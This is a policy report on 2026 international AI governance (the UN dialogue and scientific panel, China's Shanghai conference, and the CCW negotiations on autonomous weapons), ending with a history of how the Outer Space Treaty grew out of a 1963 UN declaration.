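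The panel can still be useful without recommending anything. One of its planned briefs covers how well different ways of governing AI have worked. In it, the panel could report, for example, how often outside testers have found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, and leave governments to decide whether to require such tests.

Governments have not accepted the report as an agreed account of the facts. They can comment on the panel's work in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution does not ask them to approve the panel's findings. The *International AI Safety Report* has the same limitation. However, the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, which makes it more awkward for a government to dismiss them as experts chosen by others.

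### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar issued an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries gain the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
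- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Later negotiators could reuse very little of this wording. It comes from a chair's summary, which governments did not have to approve, and they had already agreed to most of its content in the Compact, sometimes in stronger terms. In the 2024 Compact, governments wrote that they "will uphold" human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, while the co-chairs wrote only that human rights "must be considered". Governments had also given the UN a role in "shaping, enabling and supporting" AI governance, which goes beyond convening. None of the four areas includes a commitment to test models, report incidents or limit dangerous capabilities.

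In January, Camelli and de Mooij had already proposed something far more ambitious in their guidance for the NYU Center on International Cooperation. They wanted to combine the many existing initiatives into one framework, with annexes that governments could negotiate. The framework would have included a common method for evaluating frontier models. The Geneva meeting produced no draft of anything like this.

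The summary will probably be more useful for setting the agenda. The resolution requires the next co-chairs to take it into account, a standing that most chairs' summaries lack. Child protection looks like the most promising subject, because governments that disagree on most other AI issues may be able to agree on it. De Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) singles it out among the recurring themes. In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on AI and child safety, and the G7's leaders had already called in June for AI systems suited to children's ages.

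The co-chairs also admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The EU had asked for a summary that covered both agreement and disagreement, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

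### The dispute over human rights language

An EJIL: Talk! comparison of governments' speeches concludes that governments are divided over whether to base global AI governance on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements of Türkiye and Japan.

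Leaving human rights out of a speech may reflect a country's priorities as much as opposition. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so it is hardly an opponent. Uruguay belongs to the G77, but its own speech was quite different from the bloc's. A joint statement for more than 130 countries contains what all of them can accept, and many of them came to Geneva mainly to talk about access to technology.

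In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs for a summary stating that human rights law already applies to how people design, sell and use AI. They also wanted it to call for companies and governments to check for harm to human rights before it occurs, and for bans or moratoria on some uses, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring that leads to worse treatment. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence contain no bans, and their phrase "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" closely follows the resolution that set up the Dialogue.

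Supporters of human rights language have an advantage in the next round because governments already agreed to it in the Compact, where they committed to pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law". A delegation that wants to leave this language out of the next text will have to explain why it accepted it in 2024. But governments do not have to repeat it, and a short list of priorities about computing power and training could easily omit it.

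According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments because it fits the UN's work on development. The UN already does a lot of this work, but with little coordination. On the last afternoon in Geneva, officials reported 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A 2025 UN review of digital policy had called for this mapping of initiatives. Governments could agree to improve coordination without settling their argument about human rights.

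### Shanghai, ten days later

China held its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, together with a high-level meeting on AI governance. President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, and Guterres attended. The meeting produced two texts with very different standing.

The broader text is a chair's statement, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Its 15 points range from open-source software to energy. It uses phrases such as "the Conference recognized" and "we should", but it is the chair's own account of a meeting that drew people from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Some of the safety points go further than the four areas of convergence from Geneva. The chair wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and called for global crisis management and emergency response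 mechanisms. The statement mentions workers' rights and the equal rights of countries, but not human rights.

The other text, which 29 countries signed during the conference, is an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. It will be based in Shanghai and help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Any country may join, and the organisation's principles include respect for national sovereignty. The chair called it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and also expressed support for the UN's Dialogue and panel.

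The new organisation could compete with the UN, depending on what it does. It focuses mainly on capacity-building, which governments ranked first before Geneva. If Shanghai offers computing power and training while the UN is still discussing priorities, developing countries will have good reason to accept. The United States has also been gathering partners. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI linked to an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals.

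### What a smaller group can settle

The founders of the Shanghai organisation could agree on its headquarters, aims and principles because any government that disliked them could stay away. At the UN, a government that objects stays in the negotiations and tries to change the text, which may be how the declaration disappeared from the draft resolution in 2025. De Mooij likewise writes that the Dialogue's inclusivity gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

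A group of 29 can mostly decide only what its own members do, such as pooling money, training officials and sharing models. It cannot set testing rules for American companies, and it probably would not want to set strict ones for Chinese companies.

For the most dangerous models, which governments agree matters much more than how many. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If these two agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, the deal would cover about 90% of that computing power. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 did not include the United States or China, so they could not deliver it.

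PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) compares this with nuclear technology in 1953, when Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to accept international oversight. Four years later the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating, because both had decided that it was better to have some view of what the other was doing. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because governments ran the nuclear programmes of the 1950s, while private companies build most frontier AI, and because inspectors can measure uranium far more easily than a model's abilities.

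Some questions do need the wider group. If the United States and China agreed on tests for new models, other countries would have to accept the results, including any limits on which models they could buy. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips are concentrated in the same two countries. Only a universal forum gives all the others a formal say in who gets access and on what terms. Wording that the whole General Assembly has accepted also carries more weight in later UN talks.

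The two leading powers, the United States and China, could plausibly settle technical rules between themselves and then bring them to the UN for wider acceptance. They would have to agree first, and most other governments might resent being handed a finished deal.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will have the panel's next annual report to work with, and a new Secretary-General will be in office, since Guterres's term ends in December 2026.

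Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar. Besides writing a summary, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The resolution does not specify what form these understandings should take or what happens if governments fail to agree. Companies and civil society can contribute ideas but will not be parties to the result.

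Any common understandings will go to the review of the Compact, which De Mooij dates to September 2027. Brookings places the review at the same time as the May session, but this must be a mistake, because the review is due at the Assembly's 82nd session, which will not have started by then. If the co-chairs have no agreed text in May, they may still have the summer to reach one.

Governments may also decide at the review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution calls for annual Dialogues, alternating between Geneva and New York, but ties only the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues to particular UN meetings. Some participants in Brookings' July discussion understood that the mandate covered only one more session.

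## The draft text on autonomous weapons

The UN's AI panel and dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. By early September 2026, 76 states were willing to negotiate rules on the basis of a shared draft. Governments then adopted a weaker version by consensus, and in November opposition from Russia and the United States kept them from opening treaty negotiations. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 writing "an instrument" that may or may not be binding.

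### A convention that works by consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Five attached protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, and one of them bans blinding lasers. Governments adopted the latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Those who want binding rules on autonomous weapons hope to add a sixth protocol.

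The parties decide by consensus, which allows individual great powers to block decisions, as Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person operating it. For example, a drone might circle over a battlefield, recognise a tank with its camera and strike without a further command. In 2013 the parties called for expert discussions of such weapons. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

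The group's first important text was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. The parties affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. They also agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles concern legal reviews of new weapons and the risk of terrorists acquiring them. The list does not define autonomous weapons or prohibit anything new.

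In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Governments that wanted a treaty could see the elements as its first draft, and those that opposed one could accept the task because it committed them to nothing further.

### The version of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group. In 2024 he combined states' proposals into a rolling text, and the group worked on it for two and a half years. The version of 18 December 2025 is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

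The draft has only one pair of square brackets, around the opening words of the definition, which makes it look more settled than it was. The introduction calls the consensus provisional and adds that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph in December and withdraw its support later if it disliked another one.

The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters in advance or if its user only wants to destroy objects.

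The draft text sets three prohibitions on the use of these weapons. Nobody may use a system that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Nobody may use a system whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. Nobody may use a system to direct an attack at civilians. Under a fourth provision, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures.

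All other systems would be legal but subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The qualifier leaves room for different degrees of supervision. A gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea might need less of it than a drone over a city. The text says states "should" ensure this control through measures such as these:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with "due regard for ethical considerations".
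- Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Users can deactivate the system in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The system operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

Some of the draft text repeats language agreed earlier. The sentence that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" closely follows one of the 2019 principles, and India later described the group's elements as building on those principles. Since the same group wrote both texts, this is fairly good evidence that the draft borrowed from the principles.

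### The count of 76 states

The figure of 76 comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. It read governments' statements and counted the governments that supported moving to negotiations based on the text.

In September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement on behalf of 42 countries, which called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A working paper brought the total to 46 by the end of that year. Another 26 countries joined in March 2026, some of them through a group statement by the African parties, and four more signed an updated Brazilian statement at the final session. Seventy of the 76 countries are parties to the CCW, making up about 55% of its membership.

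The method is open and the arithmetic is correct, but the count has three limits. A country can be counted because its regional group made a statement, even if its own diplomats said nothing. Some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a binding treaty. All 76 were referring to versions from between May 2025 and the morning of 31 August 2026, before the largest cuts. It is therefore wrong to say that 76 states accepted the adopted report as a basis for negotiation, although many of them probably would.

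Under consensus, a majority could not make the text the basis for negotiation anyway.

### The last week of talks

The draft report that In den Bosch circulated in July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked the group to restore it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank stays a military target, but a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes it. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the December version had not contained either.

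The July draft was also stronger than the December one because it required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that do not appear in the December text. Commanders would have had to know how a weapon was likely to behave, and investigators would have had to be able to find out why it had chosen a target.

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch presented a revised draft and explained his changes paragraph by paragraph (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He had removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful systems because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. For another paragraph, he took wording from the convention's preamble,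 which every party had already accepted.

Most delegations that spoke that day could accept the draft. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia and the United States were positive but wanted more changes.

The group adopted the report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. In den Bosch had told them that they would "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that treats a meeting running past midnight as if it had ended on time. The table compares the result with the December version.

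| Subject | December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | combination "operating together" that is capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | use prohibited | restrictions kept |
| Making and transferring such systems | states "shall refrain" | removed by the chair on 3 September |
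| Human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Law that users must comply with | "international law, in particular" humanitarian law | law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | absent | absent, after appearing in the July draft |
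| Restriction to military objects | included | removed by July |
| Changes by the system to its own mission parameters | no significant change without human intervention | missing, according to France |
| Reviews of modified systems | states "should" review significant changes | missing, according to France |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists most of the deletions, as well as the removal of references to the weapons' design and development. The group is also part of the campaign for a treaty, but government statements support much of its list. The week after the adoption, Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France said countries still had to settle the limits on mission parameters, the reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing and the practical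 side of accountability. Both statements were made at a preparatory meeting and are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Human Rights Watch may have overstated the change on one point. It says the text now covers only humanitarian law, but In den Bosch described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is a little wider because some human rights law continues to apply during wars. His phrase is still narrower than the December wording.

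The new word order in "control and human judgment" matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to apply "human" to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text explains elsewhere that people exercise the control. Italy said they may do so "directly or indirectly".

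At least one provision, on legal reviews of new weapons, seems to have become firmer. In the December draft, states "should" conduct these reviews. On the last evening, Turkey's delegate listed the provision among the paragraphs that used "must". But Turkey also put on record that "must" only reflects duties a state already has, so the change may make little difference.

### Who asked for the cuts

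No official document names the governments that demanded the last deletions. Austria told the preparatory meeting only that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Citing two diplomatic sources, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Washington had also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. One diplomat read this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus.

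IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a fuller account by the Washington Post, which reviewed documents and spoke to three people who knew about the closed meetings. According to that account, Russian and American diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the clause on ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

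The first two deletions match the other evidence. The third is harder to trace, because the December text has no rule worded that way. Its closest clause calls for a person to assess legal obligations regarding how the system identifies, selects and engages targets. The newspaper may have been describing that clause or a later version of it.

Together, the reports make it very likely that Russia and the United States were behind most of the final cuts, but they were not behind every change between December and September. The restriction to military objects disappeared before the last session, and the chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, although he did so to satisfy delegations he did not name.

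### What the definition leaves open

The agreed definition was probably the group's biggest achievement. The US delegation said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us", and governments that disagree about nearly everything else in the text support the new wording.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the definition leaves important questions unresolved. Earlier drafts required components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. This excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate "together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second confirm it and a computer choose which weapon fires, and the combination can change from one attack to the next.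 Sari thinks the new wording could cover parts of such a network merely because they could contribute. If so, states might have to legally review equipment that people would not normally call a weapon.

In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Before the adoption, he also read several understandings into the record, which appear in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An anti-tank drone should therefore remain within the definition, since it can kill the crew even if its user only wants to destroy the tank.

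Another of his understandings concerns a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have chosen. The text seems to exclude systems that attack only such a group. If an officer picks out a particular column of tanks and launches missiles that home in on it, the missiles would probably fall outside the definition. Drones sent to destroy any tanks they find in a valley would fall within it, because the drones select which tanks to attack. Governments may well disagree about cases in between, such as a column that splits up after the launch.

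### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report recommended that the parties endorse the elements at their Review Conference in November and decide by consensus how the work should continue. It did not call the elements a basis for negotiation. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, published a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation a year and a "draft protocol" by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft within a year.

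Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Over the following days, delegates in closed meetings changed both the verb and the noun in Schialer's draft. The stages in the table come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | negotiate | a draft protocol |
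| Thursday 19 November, evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", in brackets | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", in brackets |
| Friday, afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday, late | negotiate | first a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
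| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the intermediate stages are less certain than the first and last. Other accounts confirm the outcome. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties gave the expert group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide after the drafting is over. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a note for law students in Lausanne, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text.

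Løvold's headline blames both powers, but his account of the last hours describes only Russian objections. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States had opposed a treaty mandate throughout, so it had little reason to object once Russia did.

The word "elaborate" is less damaging than it may look. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the parties told the group in 2021 to elaborate possible measures. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the 2026 mandate for autonomous weapons specifies only an instrument, and any party can block the choice of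 a binding one.

### The arguments about new rules

The United States and Russia maintain that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, and its delegates argued that the experts needed more time because the technology is changing quickly and governments have not agreed on how existing rules apply. According to Le Poidevin, India and Turkey support the American position.

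Negotiators in Geneva all agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its general rules are precise enough. Suppose a commander launches drones to attack artillery in a village, and one of them destroys an ambulance. The commander did not choose the ambulance, and the programmers may have met their specifications. Humanitarian law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how predictable a drone must be before a commander may reasonably launch it. The deleted requirement would have made predictability an explicit condition, though without giving a figure. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of new rules see accountability gaps here because the law places duties on states and people, not machines.

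The American concern about legal accuracy has some merit. On 3 September the US delegate asked the group to state existing legal principles correctly and to mark clearly anything that went beyond them. A text that presented a new safeguard as existing law could mislead people. Countries also have different obligations, since some, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the 1977 protocol that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. But the group could have met the concern by keeping predictability and ethics as recommendations, with "should", so accuracy cannot fully explain the cuts.

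Swiss diplomats presided over the conference. Ambassador Julien Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Their description is partly justified, because the group was instructed in 2023 to write elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself. But Switzerland had wanted more. In September its delegation had said that simply renewing the old mandate would not be enough.

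The Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the decision "an empty agreement". His description is too harsh if the group uses the two years to restore some of the lost safeguards. But the mandate does not require it to, and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed in the last hours.

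The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also published a new count during the conference, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. The figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 76, which measured support for a particular text.

### Are the weakened elements still useful?

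Several governments disliked the cuts but still wanted to use the resulting text. Austria called the elements a "solid basis", and Human Rights Watch considered them sufficient for launching negotiations. In August, the ICRC had made a similar judgement about the July draft, though it wanted additions even to that version so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

The elements will probably help most with the structure of an instrument. They define autonomous weapons, separate systems that nobody may use from systems that need limits, and state that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law. Russia and the United States accepted all three points. If either now claims that autonomous weapons cannot be defined, other delegations can point to the definition it approved.

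The safeguards are in a worse position than before September. Delegates can still propose the deleted clauses from the December and July drafts again. But under consensus, a government that objects can keep them in brackets, and it can now argue that the group has already settled on a text without them. Governments that accepted the cuts to save the report may have made their task harder in 2027. Refusing was also risky, because the group's mandate was ending and it might have finished three years of work without an agreed text.

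The report also limits how firmly anyone can rely on it. It recommends endorsing the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey declared that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Other governments could take the same position without having said so.

### Moving the talks to the General Assembly

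The General Assembly can vote, and a large majority there favours negotiations. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, introduced by Austria, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second followed a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Løvold reports that on 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The five votes against came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had not voted against the 2024 resolution, which fits the Reuters report that its position has hardened.

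If supporters moved the talks to the UN General Assembly, no single government could block a mandate or a finished treaty, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty found in 2013. The 65 or so UN members that have not joined the CCW would get an equal say. Delegates could also discuss subjects outside a convention on armed conflict, such as police use of autonomous weapons. The agenda for the Assembly's May 2025 consultations in New York already included security and ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

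The main drawback of a separate treaty is that the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither Russia nor the United States joined them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Countries under such a threat would be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that their neighbour kept. A treaty without the major powers could still discourage companies and smaller armies from developing the worst systems, but it could not control how those powers fight.

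Not all 163 supporters of the October resolution would join talks in New York, either. They voted for negotiations in Geneva, and some want the work to stay there. South Africa asked for a treaty mandate in September but warned against transferring the discussions to another forum. India and South Korea worry about rival sets of rules. Panama, which doubts the value of repeating the same discussions, suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, the convention's procedure for amendments and new protocols. Using Article 8 would keep the talks in Geneva, but the parties would still expect to decide by consensus.

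The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) predicted that governments would have to choose at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks, and they chose to extend them. The General Assembly could open its own negotiations before the expert group finishes in 2028, though many governments will probably want to see the group's draft first. If Russia or the United States then refuses to make the draft binding, supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, along with the safeguards removed in September.

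## How guidelines on outer space and nuclear accidents became treaties

Governments have sometimes turned a non-binding text into a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains all nine principles of a 1963 UN General Assembly declaration, several of them almost word for word. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents that reuse much of two sets of guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy. The earlier texts made the drafting easier, but none led to a treaty until events gave the main powers a reason to want one.

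### What the superpowers settled by 1963

Once rockets could reach the Moon, lawyers had to ask whether a country that landed there could claim it. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, trace the UN's answer to December 1961, when the General Assembly commended two principles to governments: that international law applies in space, and that every country may explore space and celestial bodies but none may appropriate them. Both were NASA lawyers, and they often rely on the US ambassador to explain what a clause means.

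The Soviet Union proposed a longer declaration in spring 1962. It did not immediately win over the whole UN space committee, according to an introductory note on the treaty by Vladimír Kopal, a Czech space lawyer. The Soviet draft would have allowed only states to operate in space and banned spy satellites. The United States was setting up a private satellite company and already used spy satellites, so it could accept neither point. By April 1963 the committee had received five drafts from four states, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The two powers then agreed that companies could operate in space if their governments authorised and supervised them, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a ban on spy satellites.

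The superpowers dealt with nuclear weapons separately. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, writes that this eased Soviet concerns and allowed Moscow to agree to the broader space treaty later. In October the General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit.

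On 13 December 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote. In it, governments said only that states "should be guided by" nine principles, but they wrote the principles as rules, using "shall" or flat statements such as "States bear international responsibility". Much of the text was therefore ready to go into a treaty.

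Nobody hurried to turn the 1963 principles into a treaty. Over the next two years the committee's lawyers worked on detailed rules for rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. In December 1965 the General Assembly asked them to consider putting the principles into a binding agreement, but only "in the future as appropriate".

### The treaty talks of 1966

By 1966 both superpowers were preparing to land people on the Moon, and delegates wanted rules in place before anyone arrived. On 7 May President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty, and on 30 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed similar principles. Both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June, and a subcommittee of 28 states began work in Geneva on 12 July.

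The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations preferred the wider scope, and the United States accepted it. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and access.

The Soviet draft restated most of the 1963 declaration, and the Americans accepted much of its wording with small changes. The table compares the declaration with the final treaty, which the United Nations (2002) reprints in a booklet on space law.

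| Principle in the 1963 declaration | Treaty article | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration benefits all mankind | I | now benefits "all countries", whatever their level of development |
| 2. Space is free for all states to use | I | adds non-discrimination, free access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of research |
| 3. No state may appropriate space | II | names the Moon; otherwise almost identical |
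| 4. International law applies | III | almost identical |
| 5. States answer for their companies and agencies | VI | almost identical |
| 6. States consult before harmful experiments | IX | adds a duty to avoid contaminating celestial bodies or harming the Earth |
| 7. States keep control of their spacecraft | VIII | adds objects landed or built on celestial bodies |
| 8. Launching states are liable for damage | VII | "a foreign State" becomes "another State Party to the Treaty" |
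| 9. States help astronauts in distress | V | adds duties to report dangers and for astronauts to help one another |

The treaty narrowed the eighth principle. Under the declaration, a launching state was liable to any country that its rocket damaged, but the treaty makes it liable only to countries that have joined.

The dates in Dembling and Arons's footnotes are good evidence that the declaration saved time. The subcommittee's working group accepted all eight articles that carry the nine principles between 27 July and 2 August, about three weeks after the talks began. The ban on national claims took only a few minutes of debate. Private activity had divided the superpowers in 1962, but neither side tried to reopen the compromise of 1963, and the Americans asked only to replace "bodies corporate" with "entities".

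### Where the talks slowed down

Most provisions without a counterpart in the declaration took longer to negotiate. The hardest concerned tracking stations, which follow spacecraft from the ground. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a station for one state to offer the same opportunity to others. If Australia let the United States build one, for example, it would have to let the Soviet Union build one too. The United States and twelve other governments objected, and the Soviet side held up other articles over the dispute. Under the final Article X, a host must consider requests "on a basis of equality", but the terms require its agreement, so it can still refuse.

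The Americans also wanted to require countries to report their activities on celestial bodies, while the Soviet Union insisted that reporting be voluntary. They settled on a promise to inform the UN and the public "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". That phrase closely follows the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which was also the model for letting countries visit one another's Moon stations. The declaration was therefore only one of several texts the negotiators borrowed from.

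The negotiators turned the General Assembly's October 1963 request into a binding ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They also reserved the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, again following the Antarctic Treaty. The last disagreement was about military equipment. The Soviet Union wanted to ban it from celestial bodies altogether, but the United States pointed out that its astronauts flew on rockets that had come from military research. The treaty allows any equipment necessary for peaceful exploration.

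Neither power was willing to demilitarise the space around the Earth, where both already had military satellites. The treaty therefore does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. India, Japan, Brazil and other countries questioned this omission, and the Soviet delegate left the matter for later. The treaty also omits President Dwight Eisenhower's 1960 proposal to the General Assembly that the UN verify every launch.

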